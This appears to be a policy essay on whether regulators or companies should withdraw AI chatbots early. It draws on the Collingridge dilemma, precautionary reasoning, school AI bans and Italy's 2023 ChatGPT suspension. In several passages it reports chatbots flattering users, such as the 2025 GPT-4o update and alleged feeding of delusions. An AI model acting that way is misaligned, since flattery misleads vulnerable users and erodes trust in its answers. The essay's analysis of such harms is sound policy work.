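The claim that early withdrawal is easy draws on an argument that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that societies face a dilemma over any new technology. Early on, they could easily change it but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

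Collingridge gave the example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone knew about these problems, but by then whole economies depended on the car. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that other technologies come to depend on the first one, so changing it means changing them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. If a company switches off a chatbot, its customers may need months to rebuild the software and working routines that relied on it.

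Collingridge thought that better prediction was hopeless, so he advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could correct, rather than advising governments to act early, while a technology is still easy to control. In his definition, a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if any damage they can't soon repair is small. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features that he thought made a technology hard to correct, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle.

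A hosted chatbot does fairly well by this standard. Training a model takes a lot of money and computing power, but replacing the version in use can take a day. An open-weight model does badly because nobody can recall the copies. Collingridge's reasoning therefore supports delaying the publication of a model's weights more strongly than it supports withdrawing a hosted chatbot.

Croy found a weakness in this advice. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and early on nobody knows how much to spend or on what. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes, because nobody knew they were worth monitoring. OpenAI had a small version of this problem in 2025, when it had plenty of data on how people rated its chatbot's answers but nothing in its release process that tracked flattery.

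Croy himself answered that ignorance comes in degrees. The electric car was new in 1990, yet people could forecast its effects much better than anyone could have forecast those of the petrol car in 1908. Likewise, Microsoft could plausibly say in 2023 that it had not imagined two-hour conversations with its chatbot, but no company can plausibly say so now. The argument from ignorance was strongest for the first public chatbots, and it regains some strength whenever a model can do something that earlier ones could not.

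The historical record is also somewhat reassuring. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds that industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks well, often after a late start. For example, they put millions of polluting cars on the road and later reduced the pollution. Control worked best where people already understood how the harm came about, or where a few competent organisations could build in layers of precaution, as in civil aviation. It worked less well where the harm depended on how people responded to an invention, or where the invention's abilities were broad and poorly defined. Chatbots present both difficulties, though a hosted model has the advantage that one company controls it. The article also warns that catching up late counts as success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

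### The precautionary principle

People who want to act before they have proof often appeal to the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law and has a weak and a strong form. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, quotes an influential statement of each. The weak one, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, says that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. The strong one, from the Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

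Under the weak form, a regulator may restrict a chatbot before anyone has proved it causes suicides. Under the strong form, the chatbot stays offline until its maker proves it is safe, which is roughly what Sutcliffe asked for.

Sunstein, an American law professor, does not object to the weak form of the precautionary principle, but he argues that the strong form forbids everything, including doing nothing. Requiring long trials before a medicine is approved protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from people who may die without them. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water could make local water systems so expensive that people dig their own wells, where the water may be worse. Each choice carries some risk of death, so a rule against taking such risks forbids all of them. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one set of risks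 and overlook the others.

The objection also applies to chatbots. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about his sudden weakness and slurred speech, and it tells him to call an ambulance. If a regulator had withdrawn the chatbot, he might have waited until morning. A strong precautionary principle would forbid the withdrawal because it might harm him, and forbid the service because it might flatter someone else into stopping her medicine. Withdrawal may still be justified, but its supporters have to count the harm on both sides, and it isn't enough to say that the service might be dangerous.

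Sunstein has since defended strong precautions in some cases. His article *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* deals with situations in which people can name the possible outcomes but cannot put probabilities on them. One rule for such situations is "maximin", choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. He thinks it reasonable when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and avoiding it does not mean giving up a great deal. If catastrophe is possible and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, he favours strong protective measures, and he names AI as an example. He accepts that this may mean "taking too many precautions". An article in Lawfare likewise calls AI a prime example of a technology that suits this approach.

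Without those conditions, maximin gives absurd results. In Sunstein's example, the rule would ban a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits because it might instead lose $10 million. He also cites the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's requirement that the worst case be realistic. For a chatbot, much therefore depends on which worst case is realistic. If a new model might give a small group the means to start an epidemic, going without it for a few weeks is a minor loss. Sydney's realistic worst cases were far milder. Sunstein adds that earlier writers' examples for maximin, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now "look badly out of date".

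Much of the disagreement over precaution disappears if both sides accept the weak form. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that weak precaution is compatible with an equally weak principle in favour of innovation, provided that policymakers fully account for the consequences of mistakes. Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, also argues that policymakers need not choose between leaving AI developers alone and holding models back until developers prove them safe. Sunstein suggested in 2003 that the response should grow with the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify a public warning, and still stronger evidence might justify legal controls.

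### Finding faults in use

The main reply to the argument for early withdrawal is iterative deployment, which means releasing successive versions to the public to learn from use and correct faults. OpenAI defended this practice even while explaining its mistake with GPT-4o, writing that "our evals [tests] won't catch everything" and that "real-world use helps us spot problems and understand what matters most to users". Two years earlier, Microsoft had said of Bing that such a product could not be improved "solely in the lab".

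The reply is strong because it accepts the critics' premise that tests cannot reveal a chatbot's faults. If they are right, withdrawing the chatbot does not reveal the faults either. After six months offline it returns with the same hidden faults, and people discover them then. Leaving it in use exposes the faults, and the company can correct a hosted model for everyone at once. In April 2025 OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night, before the rollback, and says this reduced much of the harm. The test for sycophancy that it promised afterwards should help with later models too. Collingridge had recommended much the same approach.

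OpenAI relies on learning from use only for "more subtle or emerging issues", such as changes in tone. For severe risks that it already knows about, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, it says that it tests extensively before a launch. This division is sensible, and by making it OpenAI concedes that nobody should let some harms happen in order to learn from them.

Learning from a release can also harm people who may not have agreed to the risk. OpenAI did not actively announce the April update because it expected the changes to be subtle, so users had no particular reason to be wary when ChatGPT began to praise their plans. The company has since promised to announce even small changes, and said it would sometimes try new versions first on volunteers, which is a form of staged release.

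### When correction comes too late

Iterative deployment depends on somebody noticing a harm before most of the damage is done, and some harms happen too fast for that. If a model explains to one capable person how to make a pathogen more contagious, the company can fix the model an hour later, but that person still has the explanation. A fix also doesn't help people who have already been talked into something irreversible, such as handing their savings to a fraudster.

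Other harms go unreported, often because the person affected doesn't see them as harms. Someone whose chatbot agrees that he has discovered a new physics has no reason to complain, and may give it a thumbs-up. In April 2025 OpenAI used these ratings both to train the model and to judge whether people liked the result, so users who enjoyed the flattery skewed both in favor of flattery. People outside the conversation, such as Suzanne Adams, whose heirs blame ChatGPT for feeding her son's delusions, can't rate it at all.

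Slow harms are also hard to notice. OpenAI watched the April update for two days, which was long enough to catch a change that many people found ridiculous but would have been too short to reveal that a chatbot was gradually making some users more isolated. OpenAI then restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, but the lawsuits that families filed that November allege that the model had been sycophantic and manipulative since its release. If the families are right, users caught the sudden change within days, but a milder form of the same fault had already been present for almost a year.

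A company may also notice a fault and keep it. People like a product that flatters them, so a company that removes the flattery may lose users to a rival that doesn't. Genus and Stirling report Collingridge's view that such competition makes it harder to change course, because the competitors all try to perfect the same design and stop looking at alternatives. OpenAI acted against a fault that its trial users had liked, but only after many other users had complained in public.

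### A worked example

Some invented figures show how much depends on how quickly a fault is detected. Suppose a new chatbot brings its users benefits worth $10 million a week, but there is a 5% chance that it has a hidden fault, which would cost $400 million for every week the chatbot operates. A regulator has to decide what to do over the next four weeks.

| Decision | Calculation, in millions of dollars | Expected value |
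|---|---|---|
| Suspend the service for four weeks | No benefit and no harm | 0 |
| Leave it up with nobody watching | 4 × 10 − 0.05 × 4 × 400 | −40 |
| Leave it up, catch any fault after one week and stop the service | 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × (10 − 400) | +18.5 |
| The same, but the week with the fault costs 1,000 | 0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × (10 − 1,000) | −11.5 |

If nobody is monitoring the chatbot, the expected benefit of keeping it available is $40 million and the expected harm is $80 million, so suspension is better. With monitoring, keeping it available is better, because there is still a 95% chance of four good weeks, and otherwise the damage stops after one week. But if a single week of the fault costs $1 billion, even this monitoring is too slow, and suspension is again better.

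If the fault costs $400 million a week, leaving the service up is worthwhile as long as the company catches the fault in a little under two weeks. The limit falls to between five and six days if the cost is $1 billion a week. OpenAI took about five days from the start of its April release to the end of the rollback, so for a company that worked at that speed, leaving the service up would be slightly better even at the higher cost.

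All of this assumes that the harm builds up evenly. If the whole billion occurs on the first day, a company that reacts on the fifth prevents none of it. When harm is immediate and irreversible, monitoring after release has little value, and the regulator has to rely on making the fault less likely.

Nobody knows whether the chance of a fault is 5%, and the argument for early withdrawal depends on that uncertainty. But the regulator doesn't need an exact figure. If nobody is monitoring the chatbot and a fault costs $400 million a week, suspension is the better choice when the chance of a fault exceeds 2.5%. If the company can catch a fault within a week, the threshold rises to about 9%. Judging whether the chance is above or below 9% is easier than estimating it precisely. The zero for suspension is also a simplification, because some users would switch to another chatbot that might have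 the same fault.

The example also suggests that the purpose of a suspension is to give the company time to set up monitoring. Suppose the chatbot has no monitoring yet, and the company needs one week to set it up and then another week to catch a fault. If the service stays up for all four weeks, a fault does two weeks of damage and the expected value is −$1 million. If the regulator suspends the service for the first week and allows it for the next three, a fault does only one week of damage and the expected value is +$9 million. A four-week suspension in which nobody sets up monitoring is worth zero, and in the fifth week the regulator faces the same gamble as before.

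## Unprepared institutions: more time, or adaptation in use

A suspension can also buy time for people outside the company. Schools, courts and public offices change slowly, and some critics want to hold chatbots back until these institutions have caught up. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Institutions need months or years to change their rules and habits.
2. A chatbot can reach millions of people within weeks.
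3. Until the institutions catch up, people suffer harm that a prepared school, court or agency would have prevented.
4. Withdrawing or restricting the chatbot stops this harm for a while, and the institutions use the time to prepare.

Few people dispute that institutions are slow or that chatbots spread fast, but it is doubtful that institutions will use the extra time that a withdrawal or restriction gives them. A school has less reason to prepare for a chatbot while its pupils can't use it.

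### Newton's case for slowing down

The technology journalist Casey Newton argued for a slower pace in March 2023, in Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*. ChatGPT was four months old, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google had released their own chatbots, and Newton had just been fooled by a fake picture of the Pope in a white puffer coat. He felt that AI could soon overtake "our collective ability to process it". He expected "our sclerotic government" to need time even for basic questions, such as whether people should be able to run a model as big as GPT-4 on a laptop, and which agency should regulate it. Years of covering social media had taught him that lies spread faster than moderators can respond, and he thought networks had become more resilient when they slowed down viral posts.

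Newton supported the open letter's pause on training larger models. He did not ask for the withdrawal of ChatGPT or GPT-4, and he expected the next several months of public use to help people understand where to act. His argument is therefore hard to use in support of a withdrawal, because teachers learn what pupils do with a chatbot by watching them use it.

Aviv Ovadya, who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, proposed "violet teaming" as a way for institutions to use the time before a model's release. Experts from fields such as education and journalism would get the model before the public did, work out how it might damage their institutions, and use the model itself to build defences. A withdrawal could recreate this arrangement only if such experts kept their access while everyone else waited.

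### Two rounds of school bans

Schools are a good test of the argument, because the two largest American districts banned chatbots, relented, and then banned them again. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release. New York City blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). New York's block did not cover pupils' own phones or home computers, so pupils could still use ChatGPT on those to write essays.

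The first bans were brief. By May 2023 David Banks, then New York's schools chancellor, was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT, and in August the Los Angeles superintendent said his district was looking into looser rules.

According to Chalkbeat's *NYC releases guidelines for AI in schools*, New York then took nearly three years to issue even preliminary citywide guidelines, and some schools wrote their own while they waited. New York City Public Schools (2026) called the document of 24 March 2026 a "first iteration". It sorted uses of AI into traffic-light colours and put almost everything pupils might do under yellow, which left the decision to each teacher. After an intense backlash, the city shelved the draft, and the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that it had "missed the mark". Los Angeles had launched its own AI platform for pupils, Ed, in March 2024. The platform later failed (Blume,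 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*).

Both districts imposed new limits in the first days of September 2026.

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils covered | Nearly 600,000, from classes for two-year-olds to eighth grade (about age 14), or two-thirds of enrolment | All pupils, an estimated 378,000 |
| Length | The 2026–27 school year | One year |
| What the district bars | Generative AI tools that pupils use themselves; companion chatbots in every grade | Generative AI on the district's devices |
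| Older pupils | Limited use of approved tools in high school | No exception for high school |
| Means | Switching off AI features in 38 programs | Blocking software on pupils' laptops and tablets |

The New York City Mayor's Office described the city's policy as the most expansive of its kind in the country (*Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026), but it is not a total ban. Pupils with disabilities and those learning English can keep their assistive technology (Gould, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, 2026). Teachers may still plan lessons with AI tools that meet the city's safety standards, MeriTalk SLG reported, although Gould's sources said they may not use AI for grading. High-school pupils will also have lessons twice a year on thinking critically about AI (6sqft, *NYC announces one-year ban on generative AI for public school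 students*, 2026).

Neither city seemed quite ready for its ban. Eight days before term started, New York had not said which 38 programs it was changing or how it would enforce the rules, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). Dale (2026) reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the announcement in Los Angeles surprised the school board. Parents who had come to a committee meeting to ask for restrictions had to rewrite their speeches on the spot to thank the district instead.

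### What the studies of learning support

New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* explains the department's restrictions by saying that generative AI can be inaccurate or biased, and can make it easier for pupils to skip thinking they need to do themselves. There is some evidence for the second worry, though less than one might expect given how many pupils use AI. In a 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND, 54% of American middle and high school students said they used AI for school (Stanford SCALE's *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*).

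In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University published a review of the evidence, which Education Week covered in Schwartz's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026). They searched a collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education for studies that could separate the effect of AI from other differences between students, usually by randomly assigning who got to use it, and found only 52. Of the 42 studies of tools for students, most took place in universities and just five in American schools.

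The reviewers distinguish between using AI to produce work and using it to learn. Brazilian undergraduates who had help from AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. A study of an online maths platform found that after ChatGPT came out, students began to spend less time on word problems, which they could paste into a chatbot, than on graph problems, which were harder to enter. In supervised tests, they then did worse on the word problems relative to the graph problems. Because the same students did both kinds of problem, a general decline in effort or teaching would not easily explain the difference.

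When students use AI to explain material or guide their practice, the results are better but mixed. American college students who used ordinary chatbots to study an unfamiliar subject did better on later tests taken without AI. Other studies found no benefit over a textbook or a standard practice website. In some American studies the gains were still there three days to a week later, but nobody has shown that they last longer. Students often enjoy learning with AI without learning more, so their enthusiasm is poor evidence that it helps them learn.

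*The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reported that a new review had found fatal flaws in recent papers that pool many studies and rate AI highly. AI's effects on learning also depend on the child's age and the skill in question, according to *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* (Langreo, 2026). New York applies the same rule to two-year-olds and fourteen-year-olds, which is hard to reconcile with that finding.

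The Stanford evidence gives schools a good reason to stop pupils from handing their work to a chatbot, but banning chatbots on school devices does this badly. Pupils mostly hand over their work at home, on their own phones. In class, a teacher can see what they are doing and steer them towards better uses. A classroom ban may therefore remove the more promising use of chatbots without preventing the worse one.

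The case for a ban is stronger when it applies only to young children. Hardly any of the good studies cover them, and a seven-year-old who spends a year without a chatbot probably misses little. But this case doesn't depend on the argument that institutions need more time. Schools choose their teaching materials every year, and a school can keep an unproven tool out of its lessons without restricting anyone else's access to it.

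New York's rules restrict pupils much more than staff, but teachers' use of AI deserved a closer look than it got. Earlier research found that AI saved teachers time planning lessons without making the plans worse. However, in one new study that Walker and colleagues reviewed, giving teachers an AI support tool reduced their students' motivation and confidence.

### Whether the bans produced preparation

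New York City's first ban did not prepare its schools. The city lifted it after about four months without having issued any citywide guidelines. Nearly three years of access didn't prepare the schools much better. In 2026, Chalkbeat reported, city officials still admitted they had little hard data on how much AI their schools were using. The city's record therefore counts against both the view that a ban gives institutions time to prepare and the view that they adapt through use.

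It is only one city, and four months is a short time for a large bureaucracy. A proper test would compare districts that banned ChatGPT in 2023 with similar districts that did not, to see which had trained their teachers and changed their exams by two years later.

Political pressure seems to have had more effect than either the ban or the access. A coalition of parents, teachers and students formed in New York in autumn 2025, and within a year the city had dropped its permissive draft and adopted a much stricter policy. Both districts now have a year to write lasting rules. According to K-12 Dive, the coalition already says a year is too short for a thorough review and wants the city to extend the pause.

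Alexis Hunt foresaw this difficulty in a March 2023 comment on Scott Aaronson's blog post *If AI scaling is to be shut down*. Hunt wanted to pause AI development for about 18 months, long enough for a government to draft rules but short enough to force it to act. If the government missed the deadline, it would have to extend the pause, and further extensions would then be hard to refuse.

A deadline works better with a test of readiness, and New York has not published one. Critics complain that the city has no metrics for evaluating AI tools, and that its high-school pilots have no stated learning objectives and make pupils "guinea pigs and unpaid beta testers". The city may be unable to tell in September 2027 whether its schools are ready.

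A district can measure its readiness, at least roughly. It could start by listing every program that contains generative AI and counting the pupils who use it. It could record how much of each course grade depends on supervised work, which a chatbot can't do for pupils. It could also repeat the comparison from the maths platform every term. If pupils do worse in supervised tests specifically on the kinds of problem that chatbots solve easily, they are still letting the chatbot do their practice, and the school has adapted if that gap closes. Before each pilot, the district could choose a comparison group and decide what result would count as success. The thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, but a parent could check whether the district had met them.

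Similar tests would work elsewhere, including in courts. One Florida court circuit requires lawyers to disclose their use of generative AI in certain filings (Scribner, 2026, *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*). Judges can use the disclosures to decide which filings to check more closely, but the disclosures don't show whether anyone catches the mistakes. A court could find out by checking every citation in a random sample of past filings and counting the invented ones that nobody had caught.

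For a public agency, the test might be several hundred questions to which its lawyers already know the answers. New York City could have run such a test before it launched a chatbot for local businesses, which made the news for telling them to break the law. The city was both the unprepared institution and the one releasing the chatbot, so it could have delayed the launch on its own.

### Adapting while the chatbot stays available

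Opponents of withdrawal often answer that society should change its defences and leave the chatbot alone. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm from AI as a chain in which somebody develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, this causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Withdrawal acts early in the chain, on who has the capability, while adaptation leaves the capability and its spread unchanged and acts on the later links. Adaptation can make the dangerous use harder (avoidance), stop it from succeeding (defence), or limit the damage afterwards (remedy).

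Their example is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes to a particular person under false pretences to get into a company's computers. Suppose the company makes weapons and a chatbot writes the emails. The company can make such an attack harder by keeping its employees' names and addresses off the internet. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise the emails and by requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. It can also mix false documents in with the real ones, so that if a thief gets in anyway and sells the files to a foreign government, the buyer will have trouble using them.

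Some invented figures show how these layers combine. Suppose a chatbot lets criminals send ten times as many convincing emails as before. If the company halves the number that reach its staff, halves the share that succeed, and halves the damage from each success, it cuts the total harm to an eighth, leaving 1.25 times the harm it had before the chatbot instead of ten times. These defences also work against criminals who use a different chatbot, or none. But until the company has put all of them in place, it faces up to ten times the old harm.

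The same scheme applies to homework, and schools can carry it out without any action by OpenAI. A school can make cheating harder by having pupils write essays in class. It can ask pupils to explain their essays aloud, which makes it harder to get by without learning the material, and it can give extra teaching to those who have fallen behind.

Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation will matter more as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020. Two years later, another company said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A government that wanted to prevent access to such a capability would have had to control more developers every year.

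They describe adaptation as a deliberate cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures the effect, and they call the capacity to do this "resilience". The cycle can be very slow. Society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood that it was harmful. For this reason they also support some restrictions, such as staged release, which gives institutions time to prepare before everyone has access. One of them, Markus Anderljung, has argued with Julian Hazell in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that limits on access to some capabilities will probably become more necessary as AI improves.

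### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues that such a restriction is useful only for a limited time, because of the same fall in costs (Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*). The best model at any moment is very expensive to train, but any fixed level of ability soon becomes cheap. Something that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming computer in a couple of years. A government can therefore monitor the few companies at the frontier, but it can't permanently keep a given ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, from everyone else. To keep trying, it would have to monitor more and more people ever more closely.

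Experts can still see a dangerous ability coming some time before anyone can have it. Toner calls this gap an "adaptation buffer". To prepare for hacking, she suggests using it to help the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure rework their security, and to plan for recovery from large attacks. Against biological weapons, governments could stockpile protective equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA. In her view, people can lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier or by delaying wide access through limited, targeted restrictions. She opposes trying to restrict access indefinitely.

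Her reasoning suggests that a withdrawal should last roughly as long as institutions need to prepare. Suppose a newly released hosted model can find security holes in hospital software. Hospitals need six months to close the holes, and experts expect an open-weight model with the same ability in nine. If the company leaves its model up, hospitals are exposed for six months. If it withdraws the model for six months and the hospitals work throughout, they are never exposed. Keeping the model offline for another three months would protect nobody and would deprive its users of the service.

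If the hospitals need twelve months, withdrawal helps only until the open-weight model arrives after nine. They are then exposed for three months whatever the company does. Withdrawal is therefore useful only until defenders are ready or an equivalent model is freely available, whichever comes first. But if the hospitals start work only when the withdrawn model comes back, withdrawal just delays the same six months of exposure.

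The buffer idea therefore supports a short withdrawal with a definite purpose but counts against a long one. In June 2026, for example, a US official wanted to keep Claude Fable 5 locked down until the government's own defences were ready. Toner's reasoning can support that purpose if somebody is building the defences and there is a date for finishing them. Toner also wants defenders to use the best available models to build their tools. A withdrawal that also cuts off the hospitals' security staff could extend the six months of work to eight.

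Schools lost this kind of buffer long ago. By September 2026 pupils could choose among many chatbots outside school, so districts could not delay their access to one. They could only decide how chatbots were used on district equipment.

Toner acknowledges that adaptation could fail. If AI advances very fast, several threats may arrive together while governments are also dealing with economic and political upheaval, and in that case she doesn't "particularly like our chances". Somebody might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave almost no time to adapt. She limits her argument to people misusing AI and is less confident that adaptation would protect against an AI system that escaped human control.

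### Resilience, and who does the work

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further than Toner in opposing restrictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they adopt a definition of resilience as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". They think regulators cannot assess most of AI's risks in advance, and that conventional rules fall behind the technology, a lag they call the pacing problem. Measures that strengthen society in general avoid both problems because they help whatever AI turns out to do. These include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts in government, building early-warning systems and legally protecting whistleblowers. They would also promote competition and open-weight models, but more cautiously, because these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever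 arrived.

Narayanan and Kapoor call restriction brittle. If a country relies mainly on few people having a capable model, that protection fails as soon as somebody leaks the model or learns to train one cheaply, and the country has no other defence ready.

Their best example is computer security, which they describe in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute. When programs called worms began spreading across the internet and causing billions of dollars in damage, governments did not restrict access to computers. Software companies paid people to report flaws, made browsers and operating systems safer, and released fixes faster. Later, programmers built tools that find flaws automatically, on a scale no human could match, and gave them away. Attackers could use these tools too, but defenders gained more, partly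 because they had deeper access to their own systems.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the example is less reassuring than it first appears. Attackers had the advantage for a time, and 15-year-olds brought down some of the largest sites on the web. They accept that government action might have reduced the damage in that period. They also think that restricting the most advanced AI might help defenders in the short run, but not for long, because open-weight models are only months behind. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies are still poorly defended. Browser companies had money and a commercial reason to improve their products, which a small public hospital may not have.

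Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that governments have done little of what they recommend. Resilience requires legislatures to provide money and many agencies to work together, which the US federal government does badly, whereas the president alone can issue an order to a few AI companies. So the case for adaptation has the same weakness as the case for buying time, since both depend on institutions doing work they have tended to put off.

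If institutions don't use the extra time to prepare, withdrawing the chatbot only postpones the harm and deprives users of the service in the meantime. If they do prepare, a withdrawal spares people the harm of the transition, but leaving the chatbot available lets institutions learn from real use, which is also the argument for iterative deployment. The better choice depends mainly on how bad the transition would be. It is tolerable in the case of homework, where teachers need to see what pupils do with the chatbot. But attacks on hospitals could be deadly, and hospitals can learn to patch their software without being attacked.

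### The comparison with printing, radio and the internet

Aaronson defended public chatbots in February 2023 and responded to the open letter the next month. He asked its signatories whether their reasoning would have stopped "basically any nascent technology", such as the printing press, radio, aeroplanes or the internet. If they believed in waiting until the implications were clear, he wrote, they should also say that Europe ought to have paused the printing press to avert its religious wars, and radio to prevent the rise of Hitler. He wrote that they should also say they would have trusted governments to foresee these harms and manage the pauses.

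Institutions were unprepared for printing too, and few people would now want to have stopped it, which weakens any case for restriction that rests only on unpreparedness. Governments have also misjudged newer technologies. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the United States once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. After court rulings and a change of policy, encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Teachers have had similar fears, and Edutopia's *Powerful Studies to Read on Artificial Intelligence* points out that calculators did not destroy mathematics.

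Aaronson was writing about a pause in building larger models, however, and his comparison is a weaker argument against withdrawing a single chatbot. Aeroplanes are one of his own examples, and governments have grounded a single model without ending aviation. After two crashes killed 346 people, governments around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, and American regulators did not let it fly again until November 2020. Airlines kept flying other aircraft in the meantime.

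The comparison also leaves out who is harmed while a society adapts. People who now judge that printing was worth it enjoy its benefits and did not die in the wars. Bernardi and colleagues mention pedestrians in the United Kingdom, where road collisions rose and later fell, partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. These measures came too late to help the pedestrians who had already died. A chatbot may save a programmer hours every week while it harms a teenager in crisis or helps someone commit fraud. The total benefit can still exceed the harm, but that doesn't settle what society owes to the people who are harmed. Society could protect them first, for instance by limiting what a chatbot does with minors while adults go on using it.

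Aaronson wrote that "one actual major human tragedy" caused by a generative model might be enough to make him support a pause. Hunt replied that AI would probably cause few tragedies that anyone could properly attribute to it, but a great deal of harm visible only in statistics, which would be worse. The maths platform is a mild example. One pupil learning slightly less algebra will not make the news, but the loss could be large across a whole country, and a school system that does not measure it will not adapt to it.

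Other harms would come too fast for institutions to adapt. Printing took decades to spread across Europe, whereas ChatGPT spread within weeks. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some damage, such as mass unemployment that leads to political instability, may be permanent if nobody interrupts it early. A man-made epidemic would be worse still, since vaccines and protective equipment help most when they exist before it starts. Aaronson himself did not rule out that advanced AI might one day need the same sorts of safeguards as nuclear weapons.

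## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, four months after the chatbot's release, and OpenAI blocked its Italian users. Most calls for withdrawal don't specify what would end it, but the Garante gave OpenAI a written list of conditions. OpenAI made changes and reopened the service on 28 April. Because the block was sudden, covered one country and lasted only four weeks, researchers could use it to estimate what people lose when they can't use a chatbot.

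### The order of 30 March

A data leak prompted the investigation. On 20 March a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. OpenAI fixed the fault the same day and wrote to everyone who might be affected, including 440 people in Italy. These details come from the *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), in which the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali later fined OpenAI.

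The authority based its order on broader complaints that OpenAI did not tell people it was collecting their data, had no apparent legal basis for training its models on the data, and produced false information about real people. OpenAI also did nothing to check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum age of 13. The authority warned in its press release, which Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* reproduces, that children could receive answers "absolutely inappropriate to their age and awareness".

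The complaint about legal basis had the broadest scope. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may use personal data only on one of a few listed grounds, including the person's consent, the need to carry out a contract, and a "legitimate interest" that the person's own rights do not outweigh. More than 99% of the text in the initial training of OpenAI's models came from public sources, mostly web pages, and such text contains many facts about people who have never used ChatGPT. The authority therefore thought that the training might involve the data of almost anyone in Italy.

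The authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy and gave it 20 days to respond, according to Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*. It did not tell OpenAI to switch ChatGPT off, but a chatbot cannot answer someone without processing that person's messages. L'Unione Sarda's *ChatGpt is unreachable* reported that OpenAI cut off access from Italy overnight.

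The block addressed some complaints much better than others. It kept Italian children off the service unless they knew how to get round it. But it could help Italians whose data OpenAI had already used in training only by putting pressure on the company, because the same models kept running everywhere else. Someone in Paris could still ask ChatGPT about a person in Rome and receive a false answer.

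Some Italian lawyers also doubted that the matter was urgent. The authority's president had signed the order alone, under an emergency procedure, and his colleagues ratified it on 8 April. Carlo Blengino complained on 2 April that the order gave no reasons for such haste, in a message that Benedetto (2023) quoted on a mailing list hosted by the Polytechnic of Turin. His criticism is fair, because OpenAI had repaired the leak ten days before the order and the other faults had existed since November. The best answer is that ChatGPT was growing very fast, with 1.8 million monthly users in Italy by March, so each week of delay exposed more children. That is a reason to act soon, but it doesn't explain why the authority's four members could not meet first.

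### Nine conditions and the return

OpenAI offered to talk on 3 April, and its executives met the authority's members by video two days later. On 11 April the authority set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2023). It would lift the block once OpenAI had met the first seven. The other two concerned work that would take longer.

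| Condition | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain to everyone, including non-users, how it uses their data in training | 30 April | Published a notice |
| 2. Let non-users object to this use | 30 April | Provided an online form |
| 3. Let people correct false information about themselves or, if that is impossible, delete their data | 30 April | Took requests by form or email, but was still studying how to make corrections |
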